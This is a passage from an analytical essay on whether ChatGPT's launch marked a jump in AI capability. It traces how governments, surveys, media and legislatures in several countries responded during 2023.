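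METR first paid people with relevant expertise to do software and research tasks that took from a second to 16 hours, and set each task's length as the average time of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success. The mathematics is nearly the same as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

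The unit is easier to grasp than an ECI point, but the number depends on the success rate that METR chooses. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, found that horizons at an 80% success rate were about five times shorter but grew similarly. The tasks all involve software or research, so the measure may be a poor guide to ability in the writing and conversation for which most people first used ChatGPT. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

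### Where GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fall

The ECI scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with uncertainty intervals in brackets. The time horizons for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are METR's, as reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's time horizon at 36 times GPT-3's, which works out to a little over five minutes.

| Model | Date | ECI score | 50% time horizon |
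| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | – | 9 seconds |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | 104.6 (80–112) | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 (104–122) | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 (115–133) | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 (118–131) | – |

GPT-4 scored about 7 points higher on the ECI than GPT-3.5, which came out a year earlier. That gap is almost exactly on trend, since the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, when the pace increased. ChatGPT launched between the two models and used GPT-3.5. If anything, it was behind the trend at launch, because its model belonged to a series that was more than eight months old.

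However, the data from before 2023 are poor. Epoch AI's scores go back only to December 2021, so GPT-3 has no score, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns readers to treat the early estimates with caution. In the table, InstructGPT's interval is 32 points wide, equal to four years of progress at 8 points a year. AIwire (2022) called InstructGPT a tuned version of GPT-3, while Heaven called it a tuned version of GPT-3.5. Taken at face value, the scores also imply a rise of 14 points between InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 in under two months, twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If this rise was real, no government noticed one of the largest steps of the period.

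From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the time horizon doubled about every six and a half months. This is close to METR's long-run figure of seven months, and Epoch AI describes the gain as consistent with the longer trend. Progress within that period was very uneven. The horizon doubled about every eleven months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and about every four months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The long-run trend also includes models released after GPT-4, which nobody could have used to make a forecast in 2022. The horizons of GPT-2 (2.4 seconds), GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 alone imply a doubling about every nine months, and therefore a horizon of about a minute and a half by March 2023. GPT-4's horizon was more than three times as long, so on this measure it was above the trend set by earlier models.

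A forecast based on three points is weak, though, and horizons of a few seconds depend on METR's shortest tasks. METR recalculated its growth rate without those tasks and got a result within 11% of the original, but that check covers only 2023 to 2025, so it doesn't support the figures for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### GPT-4's year in the lead

GPT-4's long lead on the ECI is the main objection to the idea that capability rose smoothly while attention jumped. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release, longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since then, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

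A long lead can mean that the leader was far ahead of its time or that it had few serious rivals. Only a handful of companies could train such models in 2023, and many more could by 2026. When more companies release models more often, each lead gets shorter even if overall progress is no smoother.

The size of GPT-4's lead helps distinguish the two explanations. In a 2026 version of the index, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2. The best 2023 model from another company was Anthropic's Claude Instant, released in August, at 121.1. Google's PaLM 2, released in May, scored only 114.7. Claude Instant was therefore about eight to ten months of normal progress behind GPT-4, which was already five months old. OpenAI did not beat GPT-4's score that year either. Its June update of the model scored 121.9, and GPT-4 Turbo, released in November, scored 126.0. A company without close rivals has less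 reason to hurry, so weak competition may also explain part of this. The best available score rose by about 7 points when GPT-4 came out, then by less than 1 point over the next eleven months.

On a graph, this looks more like a series of jumps than a steady rise. A straight line from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus passes about 3 points below GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 roughly nine months early. But a line that starts with the weaker models of late 2021 is steeper, and at that rate GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 is about a year's progress. With so few models, whether GPT-4 looks ahead of trend depends largely on where the line starts, and GPT-4's uncertainty interval is 18 points wide. Statistical tests are little help with such short series. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average.

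Even smooth progress on the index could have produced a real jump in usefulness. In the ARC-AGI example, 13 points can take a model from failing most of a test to passing most of it. Writing a usable cover letter or repairing a broken program may work the same way, since a tool that succeeds one time in five is a nuisance but saves hours once it succeeds four times in five. People who ignored GPT-3 and were astonished by ChatGPT may have been reacting sensibly to a program that had become good enough for them to use. This explanation fits the change from 2020 to 2022 better than the reaction in launch week, because developers had already been using much the same abilities for months.

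### What was continuous between 2020 and 2023

There is strong evidence that ChatGPT's launch brought no large step in capability, and little of it depends on trend curves. The underlying model had finished training early in 2022, developers already had access to closely related models, and the people who built ChatGPT said its benchmark results were much the same. The improvement since GPT-3 was large, but it had taken more than two years, and most of it was available to developers before the public took an interest.

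GPT-4 was clearly better than anything the public had used before, and it was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, perhaps by most of a year. But the improvement was less sudden than the release date makes it seem. Kahn reported in January 2023 that GPT-4 was already in testing, so OpenAI and its testers knew about the improvement before anyone else could see it.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched only fifteen weeks apart, so their political effects are hard to separate. Between November 30, 2022 and March 14, 2023, officials were responding to a new product with familiar abilities. From mid-March they were also responding to a better model, so a strong reaction may have been partly proportionate to the improvement.

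## 2023: from the launch to hearings, Bletchley and an executive order

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, reports that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, a number no earlier app had reached so quickly. New York City's education department blocked the chatbot on school devices in January, but most national governments did little until late March, after GPT-4 had come out. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) describes China, the EU, the UK and the US as all making or updating AI policy in response to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. Some officials did name ChatGPT or GPT-4 when they acted, but others were finishing work they had begun before either existed, and in some cases the only evidence of a link is the date.

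### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the authority's four complaints: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training models on that data, ChatGPT produced false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

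The link to ChatGPT is very well documented, but the authority was not reacting to the model's capabilities. Liguori and Foco cite months of heavy media coverage and a data breach. On March 20 a bug let some users see information about other people's chats, and in a later decision Garante Privacy (2024) traced the inquiry to press reports of that bug. The breach was sudden and did actual harm to a definable group of people, so it met Birkland's criteria for a focusing event much better than the launch had. It probably drew so much attention only because ChatGPT was already famous.

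On April 12, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the Garante's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data before people signed up, ask users their age, and let anyone correct or erase false information about themselves. It also had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28.

The episode took about a month. The Garante could act this quickly because it was enforcing the EU's general data protection law, in force since 2018, and needed no new powers. The European consumer group BEUC also wanted fast action, complaining that waiting for the AI Act was "not good enough" (D'Emilio and O'Brien, *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*).

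### Two open letters

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter also called for new AI regulators, certification and liability rules.

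No leading company paused, but politicians could cite the letter. Ritchie and colleagues describe how Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, did so in a House of Commons debate, arguing that companies should have to show their systems were safe.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentioned no product, so evidence of any link to ChatGPT has to come from elsewhere. The Center said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, which Yudkowsky had said no event would do by itself.

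Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also signed. He had just left Google, and he said in interviews that the latest language models, especially GPT-4, had convinced him that machines could become smarter than people much sooner than he had thought. Few people could have been better informed, so his case counts against the idea that launches only turn private knowledge into common knowledge. But this is one case, and Hinton was reacting mainly to GPT-4 rather than to ChatGPT's launch.

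### What senators took the problem to be

The US Senate's best-known hearing on AI took place on May 16, before a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. He opened it with a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses.

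Altman also defended releasing models as they improve. He said this gives people and institutions "time to come to grips with this technology", unlike building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. This is the optimistic argument about gradual takeoff, and he made it to the legislators who were supposed to use that time. He also had a commercial interest in releasing models.

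In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed this hearing and five others on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Together they included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted short passages by theme and found three beliefs that company witnesses repeatedly expressed and senators adopted.

The first belief was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without adding that AI could not yet do it. Russell, who did not speak for the industry, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

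The second belief was that nobody could stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Democratic senator Cory Booker both compared it to a genie out of its bottle. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. The third belief was that American companies were building AI to serve American values. The Democrat Chris Coons worried that Chinese developers were building the Communist Party's values into their AI.

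Senators who held these beliefs saw the problem as a lack of rules in a race that would continue anyway. That helps explain why they talked more about safeguards than about stopping it. Leach goes further, arguing that the beliefs led senators to neglect present harms such as discrimination and energy use, and made limits on the companies unthinkable.

The evidence for the last point is weaker. Leach was looking for framings that favoured industry, and quotations chosen to illustrate a theme cannot show how common it was. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's own list classes only eight of the 21 as purely industry. Several others had present or past ties to it. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were also willing to limit the companies. In September 2023 they proposed an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose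 models such as GPT-4, but Congress did not pass their proposal.

### Voluntary promises and closed meetings

Three days after Altman testified, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met in Hiroshima and started a joint process on generative AI. They described the technology as increasingly prominent across countries and sectors but did not name ChatGPT. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, counts the Hiroshima process among the first international initiatives devoted to generative AI and attributes the controversies behind these initiatives to ChatGPT's launch. On October 30 the process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

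The White House also began with promises from companies. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google's parent company, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on May 4. On July 21 those companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, agreed to test models for dangers before release, let outsiders help with the testing, protect the models from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best already released, and the text listed GPT-4 as the first example of a released model. This documents a link to a launch, but it also means that these promises did not cover the products that had caused the concern.

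Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow a way to learn about AI, so he held nine closed "Insight Forums" between September 13 and December 6 instead. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and union and civil rights leaders attended the first. Schumer asked whether government had to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. The forums made it common knowledge among senators that the issue mattered, but the participants did not agree on what government's role should be.

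### China's rules for generative AI

China had binding rules in force by August, before any Western government except Italy had taken binding action. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft on April 11, less than a month after the Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot. The regulator and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures in July. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data, keep prohibited political content out of their models' output and label some of that output. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

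The agencies relaxed the draft before adopting it. They exempted research and internal use, and replaced a requirement that content be true and accurate with a duty to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

The evidence that ChatGPT prompted all of this is mostly timing, and one date counts against it. On November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch, Chinese regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covered AI-generated images and voices as well as programs that write text or answer questions. China's 2023 measures extended this existing system. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the regulators were mainly preparing for the Chinese products that ChatGPT's success encouraged.

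### How the launch changed the text of the AI Act

EU governments agreed their joint position on the AI Act on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT launched. The agreement concluded months of negotiation, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), so the launch can have had almost no influence on it. But the text already contained a new part on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many different purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. Under this part, a later regulation would have specified which of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems applied to general-purpose AI.

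Governments had therefore put off the details, and the European Parliament, which had not yet settled its own position, spent the following months working them out. The version it adopted on June 14, 2023 put duties directly on developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks and register their models. Those whose models generated content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. When it announced the vote, the Parliament gave ChatGPT as an example of what the rules would cover.

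Two outside sources also attribute the revisions on foundation models to ChatGPT: the law firm RPC's 2023 commentary *The "Unicorn Kingdom's" AI White Paper* and *The AI Act Moves Closer to Approval*.

The new rules nearly failed in November. Negotiators had been moving towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, but France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted codes of conduct instead, partly to protect their own developers. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) warned that the reversal could cause the entire law to fail. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, used internal documents to argue that large technology companies had used privileged access to officials to keep most of the requirements for foundation models out of the law.

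That verdict came too early. The final talks began on December 6, exactly a year after the governments had agreed on their position. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the question of foundation models within the first 22 hours, and that the Parliament's approach seemed to have won. They reached a deal on the whole Act on December 9. *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* (Kroet, 2024) describes the member states' approval of the text in February 2024 as uncertain until the end.

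The deal sets two levels of duties. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. GPT-3, which few politicians noticed in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or about twice the threshold.

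The AI Act would have existed without ChatGPT, and it would probably have included something on general-purpose AI. But the launch turned the regulation of general-purpose AI, which governments had postponed, into one of the main disputes over the law, and this led to duties for developers that were not in the 2021 proposal. This is the best-documented effect of the launch on binding law.

### The UK between March and November

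The British government changed direction faster than the EU, although it passed no law. On March 29, 2023, it published its plan, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as fairness and safety, to the use of AI in their own sectors, and at first the principles would have no legal force. Ministers discussed large language models at some length but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them. They classed existential risks from artificial general intelligence as high impact but low probability.

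The paper came out four months after ChatGPT's launch and two weeks after GPT-4's, and neither release had changed the policy by then. This is only weak evidence that launches don't affect policy, because officials write such papers over many months and had published an outline of this one in July 2022. The paper also raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models that needed more than a certain amount of computing power to train, an idea that became important later.

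The tone had changed eight weeks later, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24. Their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentioned risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, to lead the government's Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers had set up the taskforce with £100 million, largely to build British capability in AI. It now turned to safety, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

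Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that the UK changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, after the release of prominent models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread concern about threats to humanity's existence. In Cheung's view, deciding what policymakers regard as urgent is a distinct form of power in the digital era.

The sequence of events supports this account. OpenAI released no major new model between the white paper and the May meeting, but in those weeks the pause letter spread, Hinton left Google and the company heads came to Downing Street. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), a response to the white paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, also listed growing concern about risks to society as a whole among the major developments since March. ChatGPT and GPT-4 drew attention to these warnings,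 but British ministers acted when prominent people told them what the models meant.

People who already had proposals took the opportunity to promote them. A House of Lords committee had suggested a global AI summit in London as early as 2018. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three company heads raised the idea again with Sunak in May. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* recommended that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. In Kingdon's terms, these were policy entrepreneurs using an open policy window, though the company heads were unusual because their own products had helped to open it.

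Critics thought this gave the industry too much say over which dangers counted. EUI's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest* discusses the complaint that attention to unexpected capabilities and safety tests crowded out the question of who sets the agenda for advanced AI. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) contrasts the headlines about extinction with more ordinary worries about cheating, lost jobs and a weakened press. The white paper's principles addressed some everyday harms, but they had no legal force in March and still had none in November.

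The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls it the first high-level international process to focus on advanced AI and its safety. Olson's *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (2025) describes it as an attempt to discuss guardrails for "the boom sparked by ChatGPT". Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised particular risks from the most advanced models, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China both signed, although some in Sunak's party had opposed inviting Beijing. Participants commissioned a regular scientific report on AI safety and agreed to meet again.

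At home, Sunak kept to the white paper. In a speech a week before the summit, he said that companies should not be "marking their own homework" but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The sense of crisis had changed what the government focused on and which institutions it built, but it had not changed the law.

### The route to Executive Order 14110

On October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Several of its components were older than ChatGPT. Its principles on discrimination and privacy came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The order also drew on federal guidelines for managing AI risks, which Congress had ordered in a law passed at the start of 2021 and the government's standards agency published in January 2023. The idea that companies should test their models and share the results came from the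 July commitments.

The order names no product, and Biden justified it by citing the "rapid speed" at which AI capabilities were advancing. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, gave the Associated Press a more personal account. He said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, bad poetry written by AI and a demonstration of voice cloning. Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is an AI, which gave him more to worry about.

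The executive order's strictest part required developers of very powerful models to tell the government when they were training one, how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, for fear that they could help someone make a weapon. The general threshold was ten times the EU's and about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. As Ritchie and colleagues note, the requirement covered only systems more advanced than any that existed.

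Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies:

- The standards agency was to write guidelines for testing models, and the Commerce Department guidance on labelling AI-generated content.
- The Commerce Department was also to propose rules that would make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.
- Agencies that funded biological research were to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
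- Other departments were to address discrimination, the effects of AI on workers, visas for AI specialists and the government's own use of AI.

Biden could do all this without Congress because he was directing agencies already under his authority. He based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents obtain information from industry for national defence. Later presidents can revoke executive orders, and Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

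The launches had put AI on the agenda, but by autumn the timing of policy depended more on the diplomatic calendar. The executive order, the G7's code of conduct and the Bletchley summit all came within four days, and no major launch preceded them that autumn. Governments had known since June that the summit was coming, which gave them a reason to prepare announcements. Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute while in London for the summit.

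### Statements, institutions and binding rules

| Result in 2023 | Kind | Link to ChatGPT or GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter (March) | Statement | Documented: it named GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement (May) | Statement | Inferred, though Hinton cited GPT-4 |
| White House commitments (July) | Statement | Documented: the text named GPT-4 |
| G7 code of conduct (October) | Statement | Partly documented: leaders cited generative AI |
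| Bletchley Declaration (November) | Statement | Inferred |
| UK and US AI Safety Institutes (November) | Institutions | Inferred |
| Italy's order (March) | Binding | Documented, but prompted by a data breach |
| China's Interim Measures (July) | Binding | Inferred from timing |
| Executive Order 14110 (October) | Binding in part | Inferred; an official cited AI demonstrations |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models (agreed in December) | Binding once in force | Documented: the Parliament named ChatGPT |

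Statements came fastest and were the most numerous because they needed only signatures. The two institutes took longer, but each government could create its own without a legislative vote.

Every binding rule in the table builds on a law, rule or proposal that existed before November 30, 2022. The Garante used a data protection law from 2018, and Chinese regulators extended rules they had issued days before the launch. Biden relied on a law from the Korean War. European negotiators amended a 2021 proposal that was already on the legislative timetable. The US Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, and although it held the most closely watched hearings of the year, it ended 2023 without a law on general-purpose AI.

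## How much of the 2023 response the launch explains

Official documents tie only some of the 2023 measures to ChatGPT or GPT-4. Surveys, bill counts and records of public debate can help assess the influence of ChatGPT's launch on the rest, because several cover the months before and after it. They can't fully isolate that influence, because much else happened in 2023 and nobody can observe the year without ChatGPT's release.

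### Local officials before and after

The best survey evidence on politicians comes from Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They received 524 complete responses from elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 from a new sample asked the same questions in spring 2023.

| Opinion | 2022 | 2023 |
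| --- | --- | --- |
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The rise in support for regulation is too large to be sampling error. With random samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the true rise was probably between 12 and 24 points. A change in party balance doesn't explain it either, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans, who are less likely to support regulation. Support grew faster among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Democrats started at 75%, so they had less room to rise.

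On more specific questions, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, surveillance or democracy between 2025 and 2050. They also found no significant change in support for any of 15 policies, such as bias audits of hiring software or a tax on robots. Many officials seem to have decided that the government should do something about AI without changing their minds about what AI would do or which policies would help.

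A launch that worked through common knowledge would have roughly this effect, making people readier to act without changing their own forecasts much. The growing pessimism about 2100 doesn't fit that account, although Hatz and colleagues also used that question in a separate experiment, which makes it a less clean measure. The stable answers are weak evidence too, because each official saw only five of the 15 policies. With about 170 answers per policy in each year, a change of less than about 11 points is hard to tell from chance.

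Two surveys can show that opinion differed between two dates, but not when it changed or whether it was already changing before the launch. The results would be the same whether support for regulation jumped by 18 points in the week ChatGPT came out or rose by 1.5 points every month from spring 2022. Hatz and colleagues also had no comparison group, because every American official lived in a country with ChatGPT. They questioned different people each time, so they couldn't track whether individual officials changed their minds.

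Other possible causes fall in the same year. Image generators became popular, Microsoft and Google released chatbots, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter appeared. The second survey ran in May and June 2023, when Sam Altman testified to the Senate and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such influences. Officials could also support regulation without committing to anything, because 57% thought their own local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half didn't feel informed enough to make them.

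### When public concern rose

Surveys of the general public give a better idea of the timing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports six years of answers to the same question. Respondents say whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Year | More concerned | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
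| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% |

The whole rise in concern among adults in general took place between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey ran from December 12 to 18, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. ChatGPT had already launched by then and had more than a million users, yet concern was one point higher than the year before. American opinion changed between mid-December and early August, a period that includes the spread of ChatGPT but also GPT-4, the open letters and the Senate hearing.

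Greater awareness of AI accounts for little of the rise in concern. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose only from 26% to 33%. In both surveys, these adults were less worried than those who had heard a little, so movement from the second group to the first should have reduced concern slightly. Instead, concern rose within both groups, by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little.

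Since August 2023, the share of all adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI has improved enormously. People may have adjusted once and then grown used to further progress, which would be consistent with the threshold example. But the survey question is about feelings, and people can come to see AI as much more capable without becoming more worried. Concern did keep rising among young adults, and in 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited for the first time. Worry about jobs is a likely reason, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

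A similar change took place in Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023. They asked whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, including who gets a loan, which prisoners to release and when to stop a patient's therapy. Averaged across the seven kinds, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

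None of these decisions involved a chatbot. Baumann and colleagues had asked people to think of AI already in use, such as voice assistants and facial recognition. Software for scoring loan applicants had not suddenly got worse, but by 2023, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. ChatGPT's fame seems to have affected how people judged quite different products. This study has the same weaknesses as the American survey of officials.

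Global opinion has been less one-sided. The *AI Index Report*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that both optimism and nervousness about AI rose in 2025.

### Who was talking, and about which dangers

News coverage responded much more strongly than opinion. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted AI articles on a selection of news sites and found that the average rose from 132 a month in the six months before the launch to 842 a month afterwards. Some sites had barely covered AI before the launch, but even Forbes, which had covered it most, published more than six times as much afterwards.

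The attention brought little hostility on Twitter at first. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that awareness of AI was at its highest in three years after ChatGPT's release, but overall sentiment towards AI did not change significantly. Illustrators were an exception and disliked generative AI, mainly because companies had trained models on their work without permission.

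*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* examined 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between the launch and February 1, 2023. It used the occupations people gave in their profiles to estimate how much their work relied on programming, mathematics or writing. People in technical jobs tended to join the discussion early and to like ChatGPT, while people who wrote for a living tended to join later and be more sceptical.

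The discussion therefore grew more critical over those two months, mostly because sceptics joined it rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds. A politician who followed the debate online could easily have thought that existing participants had become more critical. New critics joining the debate can't explain Pew's results, because Pew surveyed a representative sample of all adults, including those who never post. The tweets also stop before GPT-4 and the pause letter, so the two findings are compatible. ChatGPT could have attracted attention in the winter, while most of the new worry came in the spring and summer.

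*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. The number grew much faster from January 2023. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces, people in business 15 and politicians 14, so politicians did not lead the discussion.

Bruinsma and colleagues also noted which risks, if any, were central to each argument. Short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, were central to 31 pieces, and long-term risks, including human extinction, were central to 11. The other 32 were not mainly about risk. No politician or computer scientist wrote a piece centred on long-term risk. The sample is small, and the researchers divided the articles among three readers, so the labels depend on individual judgement. Still, the results suggest that the launch gave academics an audience for concerns that politicians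 were slow to take up, and that most of those concerns were about the near future.

### Counting bills

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 181 AI bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. The number would probably have risen even without ChatGPT, because 2023 was the first year of a two-year Congress. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, and members usually introduce more bills in the first year than in the second. The number of federal regulations related to AI grew by a smaller proportion, rising 56% to 25.

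The number of AI bills in state legislatures rose too much in 2023 to be explained by the few states, including Texas, that hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Hatz and colleagues cite 191 bills that year, an increase of 440% on the year before, which implies about 35 in 2022. The 2023 total was also higher than the nearly 150 bills that Jacobson and colleagues counted for the previous four years together.

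Only 14 of the 191 bills became law, and most of the new laws had little to do with chatbots. Six states limited the use of AI in profiling as part of wider privacy laws. Others dealt with law enforcement or set up groups to study AI. Three states passed laws on deepfakes and generative AI in political advertising, which were more clearly connected to the new products. The totals also depend on what counts as an AI law. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports 49 state laws for 2023.

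State AI legislation kept increasing after the novelty of ChatGPT wore off, which suggests it was more than a passing reaction to the launch. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState, counts 634 state bills and 99 new laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that the most active subject in 2026 was companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner. Six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had passed laws on them or on similar products that year. By then, legislators were worried about other products and no longer needed the November 2022 launch as a reason to act.

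### Barnett's argument and the replies

In November 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people worried about AI catastrophe had badly misjudged politics. In many of their stories about the future, the rest of society ignored the danger until it was too late. This made some sense if AI arrived as Yudkowsky had imagined in a 2011 debate, with a small team in a basement whose program suddenly improves itself and takes over. Nobody would regulate such a project because outsiders would not know about it.

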